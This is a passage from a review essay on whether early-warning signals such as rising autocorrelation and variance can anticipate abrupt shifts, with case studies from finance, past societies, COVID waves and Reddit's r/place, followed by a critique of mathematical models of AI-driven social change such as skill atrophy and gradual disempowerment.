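| Action prevents all of them | 0 of 4 | 25% | 0% |

The indicator is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, responses to its warnings prevented 16 crashes, but the record alone would suggest that it had never been right.

People may also take more risk when no alarm comes, as in the model by Diekert and colleagues. Similarly, one of the simulated markets in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils* contains a bank that borrows more when recent price changes have been small. Its borrowing builds up during calm periods until prices crash, so low variance is the warning sign. In the real S&P 500, however, high variance preceded turmoil by at least one day.

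An indicator's scores on historical data aren't affected by investors reacting to it, because nobody was watching it at the time. The scores may therefore not hold once people start using the indicator. If investors learn to sell whenever variance rises, for example, the signal may come only days before a crash instead of months, or their selling may cause one.

A fair test of a warning system in human affairs therefore has to record what people did after each alarm and estimate what would have happened if they had not responded. Forecasters could keep their warnings sealed until the outcome is known, but this would withhold warnings that might have helped. Regulators could act on a random subset of alarms and compare the results. This might work for small, frequent problems at individual banks, but not for a worldwide crash, which happens once in a generation and has no comparison case.

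## Past societies, epidemics and online communities

Some societies collapsed long before anyone could publish a warning, so their records are unaffected by people reacting to warnings, which complicates financial forecasts. People can react to warnings about epidemics and online communities, but the data on these are much denser. In all three cases people drive much of the change, as they would in a regime shift caused by AI.

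### Neolithic farmers

*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes how, in most regions, the population boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years. In 2016, Sean Downey and colleagues looked for warning signals before these declines. No population counts exist for the Neolithic, so they used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a substitute, because more people leave behind more datable material. They found that autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions, as Downey and Haas (2017) summarise in *Early warning signals of demographic collapse*.

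Radiocarbon dates are imprecise, which could affect both indicators. Carleton (2021), in *Evaluating Bayesian Radiocarbon-dated Event Count (REC) models*, explains that the possible dates for a single sample commonly span centuries. Researchers usually add up the probabilities for all samples, so the total for any decade reflects both the number of events and the uncertainty about when they happened. If the true number of events varied independently from year to year, and dating errors spread each event evenly over 50 years, the summed curve would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.98. Spreading each event over 100 years would raise it to 0.99. A run of less certain dates could therefore look like slowing down, although doubling the spread in this way would also halve the variance. According to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016),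 Downey's team ran simulations to check for such problems and concluded that sampling bias and calibration error were unlikely to explain the pattern.

A more serious problem is that the team studied only regions already known to have collapsed, yet the same article calls the signals remarkably accurate. If both indicators had a 50% chance of rising together in a stable region, they would do so in at least seven of nine stable regions 9% of the time. Stable regions for comparison are hard to find because most regions went through the same boom and decline.

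### Pueblo societies

Tree rings largely solve the dating problem, because they can show the exact year a tree was felled. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees felled each year for buildings in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300. Building came in bursts, and in the lulls between them, communities broke up and people changed their architecture and pottery.

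The team suggests that people gradually lost faith in the established way of life but kept to it because their neighbours did. Their model tracks the average attitude A, from −1 (everyone is content) to 1 (everyone wants change):

A(t) = tanh(P + cA(t−1) + σξ(t))

Here P is how serious people's problems seem, c is the pressure to agree with others, and the last term stands for random events such as droughts. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. With c set to 1.5 and weak noise, raising P from 0 to 0.2 moves the average attitude only from −0.86 to −0.65, but the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.39 to 0.87. When P passes about 0.21, the contented state disappears and the attitude jumps to about 0.92.

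Nobody can measure attitudes from 1,000 years ago, so the team assumed that unrest would also disturb building. Autocorrelation and variance in tree felling rose before four of the five transformations. Compared with randomised records, the rises in autocorrelation had a combined p-value of 0.0038. Drought alone is an unlikely explanation, because poor years for maize had occurred throughout without ending a period. The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the region during a severe downturn in the climate. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this transformation to outside pressures, which fits the theory, though they note that this part of the record is short and noisy.

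The comparison with randomised records is weaker evidence than it seems. Every period in the study ended in a collapse, and the team chose the collapse dates by eye. The indicators could also have risen simply because people were building more, since the team analysed the phases in which building grew. Archaeologists recover only some of the timber, so chance adds a variance to each yearly count that is roughly equal to the average count. Suppose building really fluctuates by 20% around its average, with an autocorrelation of 0.8:

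| Average trees recovered per year | Real variance | Variance from chance | Measured autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 0.64 |

Both indicators rise even though the society is as stable as before. The randomised records keep the original's overall autocorrelation but not its growth, so they don't rule this out.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compared two neighbouring Pueblo regions, Mesa Verde and Zuni. By the end of the 1200s, everyone, probably well over 25,000 people, had left Mesa Verde. In the Zuni region, people stayed but moved from small, scattered settlements into planned towns of up to 1,500 rooms. Before these changes, settlement sizes became more varied in both regions, but plaza sizes became much more varied only in Mesa Verde. The team interprets the change in plaza sizes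 as a sign of religious and political factions.

The comparison suggests that a signal in one variable may show that a society is about to change, but not how badly it will end. Two regions measured in 50-year steps can't establish a general rule. Whether there was a warning also depended on the variable chosen, since the departure from Mesa Verde was part of the same exodus that came without a clear signal in the tree-felling record.

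### COVID-19 waves

An epidemic has a known threshold at R = 1, where the reproduction number R is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1. When R is below 1, travellers still bring some cases into a country, but a small cluster of extra infections dies out. If people stay infectious for ten days on average, and ignoring the incubation period, the recovery rate, at which cases return to their usual level, is (1 − R)/10 per day. Extra infections halve in 14 days when R is 0.5 and in 69 days when it is 0.9. The recovery rate reaches zero at R = 1, so warning signals should rise before a new wave.

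In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) computed ten early-warning indicators for each of 27 European countries before the second wave. In theory, all but one of these indicators should rise before such a wave. Of the 270 trends, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls.

The second wave began to build before the first had finished. R climbed from its lowest point to its next peak in a median of 42 days. Even if R had stayed at 0.5 throughout, about 12% of the first wave's infections would have remained after 42 days. As these leftover cases declined, the fluctuations shrank and hid any slowing down. The problem gets worse as R approaches 1, because recovery slows and the leftover cases also take longer to disappear.

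Dablander's team confirmed this explanation with simulations. When they held R at 0.5 for 200 days before letting it rise, most of the indicators worked well. When they held it there for only 25 days and then raised it quickly, the standard test for a rising indicator almost never detected the coming wave. Treating a fall as the warning wouldn't help, because the indicators also fell when no second wave followed. In these simulations the variance fell less before a second wave than without one, so the AUC was still high. But a health ministry watching one country can't know how far the variance would have fallen without a second wave.

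O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, reached a more favourable result for the second wave, using 24 countries and a different method. They restarted the analysis after each wave, used all the data since the restart, and counted a warning when an indicator stood two standard deviations above its running average for two days in a row. The table shows the share of waves missed, averaged over all their indicators, and the average timing of the best one, which combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness:

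| Wave | Share missed | Average timing of the best indicator's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 14.6 days before the wave |
| Second | 27% | 13.2 days before |
| Third | 22% | 5 days after it began |

The poor result for the first wave fits the theory, because R was already well above 1 when the virus arrived, so the system wasn't approaching a threshold. The later results are harder to interpret. O'Brien and Clements didn't remove the trend from the case numbers, so some warnings may only have shown that cases had started to climb. They also didn't give a false positive rate. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* points out that the one study that reported success before the first wave, in seven of nine countries, gave neither a false positive rate nor a lead time.

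The signals may work better for diseases that return slowly. O'Brien and Clements cite a case in Kenya where variance and autocorrelation rose before malaria resurged. In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (2022), Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues conclude that the signals can detect a new COVID-19 outbreak if R rises slowly and very large random jumps are rare. Even then, health officials may do better to estimate R directly, which Dablander and colleagues suggest could be as cheap and more reliable.

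### Fights over a shared canvas

The social media site Reddit has run an event called r/place three times, most recently in 2023. Users share a canvas that starts blank, and each can recolour at most one pixel every five minutes. Communities organise to draw flags, logos and characters, defend them, and overwrite other communities' drawings. In 2022, 10.4 million people made 160 million changes in three and a half days.

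*Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) treats each image as a small system that could tip. The system's state is the share of pixels whose colour differs from the one they held longest over the previous three hours. A transition occurs when this share exceeds 35% and is at least six times its average over those three hours. The definition includes attacks that the defenders later reversed, so some of these transitions are not regime shifts, which have to last.

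The researchers used 24 variables to describe each image at five-minute intervals. These included the standard indicators, such as variance and the share of damaged pixels that users had repaired, and others specific to the game, such as the number of active users and the complexity of the image. For most variables, they also included averages over earlier periods, going back seven hours. They trained a set of decision trees to predict the time left until the next transition. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the variables, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

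An early version of the model learned to treat stability itself as a sign of an approaching transition, because a sudden change is only possible in an image that has been stable. The researchers corrected this by using only moments that followed a stable period. They also put all the data from each image in the same set, either training or test.

The model detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes in 2022 images it hadn't seen, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. Its AUC was 0.835 for a 20-minute horizon and 0.698 for six hours. A model trained on all the 2022 data did only slightly worse on the 2023 event, which had different colours, canvas sizes and participants. Both models did far better than variance, autocorrelation or recovery rate alone.

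This is the strongest result so far for a system driven by people, but performance varied widely between transitions. At the 20-minute horizon, the model predicted 44% of transitions well (an AUC above 0.8) and 27% no better than chance. Falmagne and colleagues suggest that some attacks have no strategy behind them and may be impossible to predict.

Even a false positive rate of 3.6% can produce mostly false alarms when the model checks every five minutes. An image with one transition in three and a half days has roughly 1,000 five-minute steps, and only four of them fall in the last 20 minutes before the transition. The model would raise an alarm at about two of these four and at 36 other steps, so about 5% of its alarms would be true. A false alarm does little harm, since defenders only have to look at their image. But each defender can recolour only about four pixels in 20 minutes, so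 a warning is useful only to a community that can gather many people quickly.

### Slowing down and speeding up

To see what the model had learned, the researchers used a method that estimates how much each variable contributed to each prediction. Images close to a transition often had a turbulent past, a simple design or poorly coordinated users. Many also showed critical slowing down, with damage that lasted longer and attackers who outnumbered defenders. But a milder and usually earlier sign was that defenders had recently been repairing damage unusually fast. Researchers call this faster return to equilibrium before a transition critical speeding up.

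Both signs can come from the same conflict. Let x be the share of damaged pixels, let attackers damage intact pixels at a rate a, and let defenders repair damaged ones at a rate d:

dx/dt = a(1 − x) − dx

The damage settles at a/(a + d), and small deviations from that level fade at the rate a + d.

| Situation | Attack rate a | Repair rate d | Damaged pixels | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
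| At first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Defenders lose interest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 0.4 |
| Attackers become more active | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 1.2 |

The image is equally damaged in the last two rows, but recovery has slowed in one and sped up in the other. An analyst watching only for slower recovery would miss the growing attack.

This equation has no tipping point, so it explains only the direction of the signals. Falmagne and colleagues built a fuller model in which moderate damage draws in more defenders and severe damage makes them give up. In this model, recovery slowed before a bifurcation caused by weakening the defence, but sped up before rate-induced tipping caused by increasing the attack rate. In the real data, a transition could be either kind or a mixture of both, and a coordinated attack can also act as a single large shock.

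Speeding up may therefore be common where people defend what they have. For example, a government under pressure might respond to each protest faster than the last until it can't keep up. Its quick responses would look like resilience to anyone relying on the standard indicators.

### Students who stop practising

In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) studied 9,401 school students who stopped using an online maths platform before finishing their practice. The researchers compared each student's score on every problem with the average for that problem, then computed six indicators for each student. At least one indicator gave a warning for 88.2% of the students.

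That figure is weak evidence of predictive power, because the data contained only students who dropped out. The indicators are also not all independent. One is the autocorrelation and another is 1 minus the autocorrelation, so these two always give the same signal.

Saqr and colleagues emphasise that 77.7% of the warnings came in the second half of a student's record, as expected if students were losing resilience. Much of this pattern probably comes from the method, which uses a window of 50 problems. The average student solved 178, so warnings could hardly appear in the first quarter of the record. If the warnings were spread evenly over the rest, about 70% would fall in the second half anyway. The last quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third, although theory predicts that signals strengthen as the transition approaches.

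The researchers also examined possible false alarms, in which a student had warnings only in the first half of the record. In 77.8% of these 1,021 cases, the student's average score changed by at least 25% after the warning, more often for the better. Saqr and colleagues conclude that most of the alarms had detected a real change in performance. Slowing down can precede an improvement as well as a decline, but only 29.2% of the changes were statistically significant. A percentage is also a poor measure because the scores are relative to the average, so many are close to zero. A rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as a 50% change, although the difference is only a hundredth of the full mark. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to show that such changes were less common among students without an early warning.

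### Interest in electric cars

A warning signal can also point to a change people want. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market* (2025), Boulton, Buxton and Lenton analysed the share of advert views that went to electric cars on a British car-selling website from 2018 to 2023. Events such as a jump in fuel prices temporarily drew attention to electric cars. Over the years this attention took longer to fade, and both autocorrelation and variance rose, which they interpret as a sign that the market dominance of petrol and diesel cars was weakening.

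Comparing how long interest lasts after different shocks only works if the shocks are alike. If fuel prices stayed high for longer after a later shock, interest would have lasted longer even in an equally stable market. Views of adverts also don't measure purchases, and with only one market there is nothing to compare the results with.

### Why social records are hard to use

Researchers can usually measure the algae in a lake, but they have no agreed measure of the state of a society. The Pueblo studies produced different results for the same exodus because one used tree counts and the other compared settlements. Falmagne and colleagues could define the variance of an image in several ways, even with complete data on every pixel. In their model of the conflict, the variance trend before an attack-driven transition depended on the definition they used.

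Surveys are often too infrequent to show slowing down. Suppose public trust in an institution recovers from scandals at a rate of 0.5 a month, and this rate halves. The autocorrelation between successive surveys would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 if they were monthly, but only from about 0.002 to 0.05 if they were yearly. With 20 yearly surveys, the standard error is about 0.22, so nobody could detect the change.

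Definitions and counting methods also change, often because of the events that researchers want to study. If a country expands its testing and finds all infections instead of half of them, the reported cases double and their variance roughly quadruples, even if the epidemic is unchanged. The autocorrelation would stay about the same, so comparing the two indicators might show that only the counting had changed. This comparison wouldn't reveal the effect of a new definition that also changes how long people stay in a category, such as one that keeps the unemployed in the statistics for longer.

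Social conditions rarely stay the same for long, so choosing a time window is difficult. A long window includes the remains of earlier events, as in the second COVID-19 wave, while a short one contains too little data. The Pueblo team normally used 60-year windows but had to cut them to 20 years for the last two periods. An autocorrelation of 0.3 estimated from 20 yearly values has a standard error of about 0.21, so the lack of a signal before the final departure could be due to chance in such a short record.

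### What the better results have in common

| Case | Units studied | Time between measurements | Real cases without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic Europe | 9 regions | Uncertain, because dates can span centuries | None |
| Pueblo tree felling | 5 periods | 1 year | None |
| Second COVID-19 wave (Dablander) | 27 countries | 1 day | None |
| r/place | Thousands of images | 5 minutes | Many |
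| Maths students | 9,401 students | One problem | None |

The r/place study is the only one that combines many comparable units, a dense record and real cases without a transition, and the only one that reports a false positive rate on real data. The researchers could also test the model on a second event. The student data are nearly as rich, but they include no students who finished, so they can't show whether the same warnings also appear in students who finish. Daily COVID-19 data were dense enough, but the reproduction number (R) changed too fast for the standard signals to work.

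The r/place model also did well because it learned from thousands of earlier transitions which combinations of signs mattered in that game, including signs that point in opposite directions, instead of relying on a universal signal. The same approach could work for other frequent events with good records, such as conflicts on other online platforms, but it would be much harder to apply to a change that a society goes through only once.

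## Models of abrupt social change caused by AI

Critical slowing down can warn of a tipping point only if one exists. Nobody has shown that a society adopting AI has a tipping point, so the case for expecting an abrupt shift rests on arguments and mathematical models.

### Harms that build up until a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms caused by AI wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most scenarios of an AI catastrophe instead involve one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

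Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

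Several feedbacks drive the decline. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. As the harms spread, society also becomes less able to correct new ones. The hypothesis therefore implies a threshold. The decline it describes resembles that of the Caribbean reefs, where slow changes removed the safeguards before a disease struck.

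If resilience declines like this, society might recover more slowly from small shocks before the large one. But faster recovery from small shocks can hide greater vulnerability to large ones, as in the yeast model. More connections let a power grid quickly reroute electricity around a broken line, but they can also let an overload spread further. Kasirzadeh leaves the search for early-warning signals as an open question.

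Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence for an unrecoverable collapse, because economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but she doesn't define a measure of resilience or estimate any threshold, so it is unclear what to monitor.

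### Influence lost step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them, and voting and consumer choice will also have less influence. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already show how a government can become less responsive to its citizens.

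The main feedback is between the economy and politics. Companies that replace workers with AI can use their profits to influence policy, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Expectations add another feedback, because people who expect AI to take over a profession invest less in learning it, which makes replacement more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence and leave the search for thresholds to future research. They call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but a change can be irreversible without being abrupt. In their account, AI's capability drives the loss. If that capability never declines, people's influence could stay low even without a tipping point.

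Whether the feedback creates a threshold depends on its strength, which nobody has measured. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost reduces their influence over the state by half a point, and vice versa. The economic loss grows to 12.5 points, then 13.1, and levels off at about 13.3. If nine tenths of a point passes each way, it levels off at about 53. If a full point passes each way, it keeps growing. Stronger feedback also slows recovery. If influence over the economy and the state would recover equally fast on their own, a small setback takes five times as long to fade at nine tenths as at one half.

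Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the process and still fail to stop it, because using one system to protect another can just move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state while it no longer depends on their taxes.

The lack of a precise definition is a harder problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment in military systems, and suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might eventually detect it. For a steady decline, the most useful evidence would probably be a trend in the level of a measure such as labour's share of national income, rather than changes in its variance or autocorrelation. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share had stayed at around 60% in the United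 States for over a century.

### Anticipation as a cause

Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, asking why society would slide towards disaster without resisting. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedbacks that make matters worse. His historical counterexamples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

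The objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh mentions feedbacks that contain a crisis, although in her account they become too weak to do so. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but expect AI surveillance to make it less effective. Still, neither account explains in detail how organised resistance could change the outcome. Resistance would also complicate the signals, because a society that resists might show critical speeding up, as images on Reddit's shared canvas did.

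Jedlička proposes that the expectation of advanced AI can set off abrupt social change before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run. People who fear for their livelihoods might organise strongly enough to redirect or halt AI development. Supporters and opponents of AI might also form hostile blocs, or a government might suppress unrest and entrench the existing order.

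The threshold for such a change can be almost invisible from outside. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who imagined a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, one will join if one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, only one person riots. Someone watching beforehand would see no difference between the two crowds.

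Critical slowing down might precede an abrupt social change if discontent grew gradually, as in the model of Pueblo societies, but not if sudden news about AI set off the change. Jedlička doesn't specify when either would happen, and he presents his framework as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a predictive model.

### How an exponent creates a threshold

Equations force a modeller to state such conditions. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how well people can handle unfamiliar problems. This capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

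dz/dt = ηs z^γ (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is how much people explore problems themselves, which falls as they let AI do it for them. The constant η sets how fast capacity builds up, and ρ sets how fast it wears away. Existing capacity helps to build more, because people learn more from practice where there are good mentors and established routines. The exponent γ sets the strength of this feedback.

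Battu's example uses γ = 2, η = 4 and ρ = 1, and s falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at full use. The table compares the resulting equilibrium with the one for γ = 1:

| AI use | Capacity (γ = 2) | Recovery rate (γ = 2) | Capacity (γ = 1) | Recovery rate (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.96 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 0.88 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
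| 1 | 0 (collapsed) | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the exponent γ is 2, the model has a fold at an AI use of about 0.583. Capacity collapses if AI use rises past the fold, and if capacity falls below about 0.05, it won't return even when people stop using AI. When γ is 1, capacity declines gradually and recovers when AI use falls. The threshold therefore exists because Battu chose an exponent above 1. He gives a reason for this choice but doesn't estimate the exponent from data.

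The recovery rate also falls by 92% in the version without a collapse, so slowing down alone couldn't tell an observer which version applies.

Variance could even fall before the collapse. In another of Battu's equations, people's working methods vary at random, with a variance proportional to people's capacity. As capacity drops from 0.95 to 0.71, the variance within an established routine drops by a quarter, while the autocorrelation of those methods stays the same. An analyst waiting for both to rise would miss the approaching fold.

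Battu's conclusion also depends on how people use AI. If AI suggests competing hypotheses and people test them themselves, using it more can increase exploration and move society away from the threshold.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model two variables, human capability and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Those who delegate get less practice, so their skills decline and they delegate still more. The driver is K, the capability of AI relative to that of a skilled human, where 1 means they are equal.

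In the model, a society that does everything itself is stable as long as K, which rises as AI improves, is below 1. If a few people start delegating to AI, the habit fades at a rate proportional to 1 − K, so recovery slows as K approaches 1 and stops at K = 1. This point is a transcritical bifurcation with no stable state nearby, so society then moves all the way to complete dependence. Slower recovery should precede this collapse.

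Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. This threshold is below 1 because random fluctuations push people into dependence while independence is still stable. At K = 0.85, the recovery rate in the equations is still 30% of its value at K = 0.5, so much of the expected slowing would not yet have happened.

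The speed at which K changes is a bigger problem for early warning. Park and colleagues estimate K from AI scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. By this measure, K rose from 0.57 to 0.86 in a single model generation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and reached 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. An analyst would have had no slow approach to the threshold to observe. If both the model and this measure were right, AI would already have passed the threshold, and analysts would now need to look for a collapse in human skills rather than a warning of one.

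Test scores probably overstate how well AI does real work, so Park and colleagues treat their estimates of K as upper bounds. In the model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI helped preserve skills, raising average capability from 0.16 to 0.31 at K = 0.90.

### Shared knowledge on the web

People and AI systems both learn from websites such as Wikipedia, and both add to them. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models this process with five variables: the size of the shared archive, its quality, the skill of AI models, human skill and the number of questions people ask AI. If poor AI text enters the archive, both people and AI learn from worse material. People then become less skilled and ask AI more questions, which leads to more AI text.

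Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine cases, including healthy growth, collapse and repeated booms and busts. In the healthy case, the coefficient for human contributions was ten times the one for AI contributions. In the collapse case, this ratio was reversed, and people also learned more from AI than from the archive. Stricter rules for admitting AI text prevented a collapse in a similar but less extreme case.

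The simulations don't establish the "tipping points" that the paper describes between these outcomes. Each case starts from the same initial values and keeps its own settings throughout, so the results show that different settings lead to different outcomes, which is also true of a system that responds smoothly. To find a tipping point, researchers would have to change one setting slowly and look for a jump, then reverse the change and look for hysteresis. Until someone does this, there is no basis for expecting critical slowing down before the collapse.

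*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models a similar loop between human ability, data quality and AI capability. At any fixed level of reliance on AI, its equations are linear, so they can't have two stable states. Human ability also returns to equilibrium faster as reliance grows. A gradual rise in reliance would therefore produce a decline without a fold bifurcation, and human ability would not show critical slowing down.

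### Reasoning and accumulated knowledge

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge. In the model, each supports the other. A third variable, machine capability, can strengthen or weaken these links, so AI can either improve or harm human thinking in the model.

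A fold appears if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge strongly enough. As knowledge declines, it supports reasoning less, and the decline in reasoning reduces knowledge further. If AI weakens only this link, a fold requires a maximum effect at least 1.234 times as large as the original contribution, so AI at full strength would more than cancel the benefit of reasoning for learning. The maximum is 1.5 times in the paper's main example, but AI weakens the link by only about 12% at the machine capability the paper uses as a reference.

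Recovery slows before this fold, as theory predicts, with its rate roughly proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. This slowing would be almost impossible to measure. With the coefficients Jolakoski and colleagues use for people without AI, the slowest disturbances fade by about 5% a year, so the yearly autocorrelation is 0.95. If the recovery rate halved, the autocorrelation would rise to about 0.975, but the standard error with 50 yearly measurements is about 0.04, larger than the change. The team also says the slowing can't yet be used for monitoring, because the model leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people.

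With other settings, the model has a gradual Hopf bifurcation, and critical slowing down should appear before it too. Reasoning and knowledge then rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. This cycle occurs only if AI makes accumulated knowledge harmful to reasoning, and fluid intelligence swings between about 9 and 43 on a scale where 100 is normal, so the result is better read as a mathematical possibility than as a forecast.

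### Higher variance with no transition ahead

AI can also make work more variable while moving an organisation further from overload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models tasks that arrive at random and wait for a team's attention. In its example, tasks done without AI take 1 hour on average, with a variance of 0.10. With AI, most tasks need only half an hour of checking, but some contain errors that the reviewer misses, and these come back later and take a long time to repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the variance rises to 0.90.

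Suppose one task arrives every two hours on average and the team can do one hour of work per hour. Their formula then gives:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the team's capacity in use | 50% | 42.5% |
| Average wait before work starts | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Average time to clear a 10-hour backlog | 20 hours | 17.4 hours |

The model has a threshold where work arrives as fast as the team can do it and the queue grows without limit. Backlogs take ever longer to clear as the team approaches it. Here AI has moved the team away from the threshold, but an analyst who watched only the variance of task times or the average wait would raise a false alarm. Measuring how long backlogs take to clear would avoid this error.

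The queue shrinks again once less work arrives, so crossing this threshold doesn't by itself create a second stable state. A feedback loop between the queue and checking might create one. When the queue is long, reviewers have less time, so they let riskier work through unchecked, and the errors they miss come back as more work. In one example, reviewers start checking drafts at an error risk of 11%, and an increase in risky drafts raises that cutoff to 33%.

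With the numbers in that example, a little checking saves more time than it takes only if the chance of an error is above one third. When the chance is lower, skipping checks reduces the team's average workload and so limits congestion, but when it is higher, skipping checks adds to the workload and congestion could cause further congestion. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for cases in which their equation has more than one solution, but then use the least congested one. They don't examine whether a team could get stuck in a more congested state.

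### What the data support

None of these models has a threshold that anyone has estimated from observations of a society:

| Model | Fitted to data | Assumed or varied |
|---|---|---|
| Battu | Nothing | Whether a threshold exists, through γ |
| Park and colleagues | How fast people learn and forget | How people decide to delegate |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Growth of Wikipedia | All the other feedbacks |
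| Jolakoski and colleagues | Nothing about AI's effects | How AI changes reasoning and learning |
| Bartolucci and Vivo | Nothing | Task times and the response of reviewers |

The dependence model has the most supporting data, but those data don't test its threshold. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate that reproduced one observed decline in skill, and adjusting that rate could have matched almost any decline. They also closely fitted 102 national maths scores from 15 countries with only three parameters, but they used only the equation for human capability, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. On its own, that equation has nearly the same form as Battu's with γ = 1, which gives a gradual decline. The collapse appears only when falling skills lead people to delegate more, and the maths scores don't test that link. Park and colleagues call the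 threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted their equation for the archive's growth to Wikipedia data from the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the one for AI rose from almost zero to 0.96. But they didn't identify which pages AI had written, and they used Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for questions put to AI. The fit therefore shows that the number of new pages came to follow page views more closely and the number of active editors less closely. More AI writing could explain this, but so could other changes in how people edit or read Wikipedia.

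Experiments could test for a threshold more directly. Park and colleagues point out that ordinary decay models predict that skills will return once people stop using AI, whereas their model predicts that people who have lost too much skill will barely improve. Researchers could withdraw AI from groups with different levels of remaining skill and give them all the same practice. If every group recovered at a similar pace, the case for a threshold would weaken. If groups below a certain skill level failed to recover, that would be the first direct evidence for a threshold.

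## Measurements of AI's effects on work, knowledge and security

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of critical slowing down on a social shift caused by AI. Among the closest studies, *Human Values Matter* (2026) looks for slowing down and measures the distance to a fold with an indicator that goes back to the 2012 yeast experiment, but only in communities of simulated AI agents. The study of interest in electric cars used a real market, but AI didn't drive the change.

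Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, suggests that science could look healthy, with ever more papers and researchers, while falling trust and too little checking of results bring it closer to a sudden collapse. He proposes early-warning indicators for science but writes that they "do not yet exist", and he doesn't claim that a tipping point is near. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) announces "Silicon Boundaries" in nine areas, including mental health and democratic stability. Each boundary is the point where AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. Because this definition weighs harms against benefits, a society could cross a boundary without losing stability.

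Researchers monitor AI's effects, in some cases every month. But they measure the pressure on a system or its current state, not how fast it recovers from a disturbance.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

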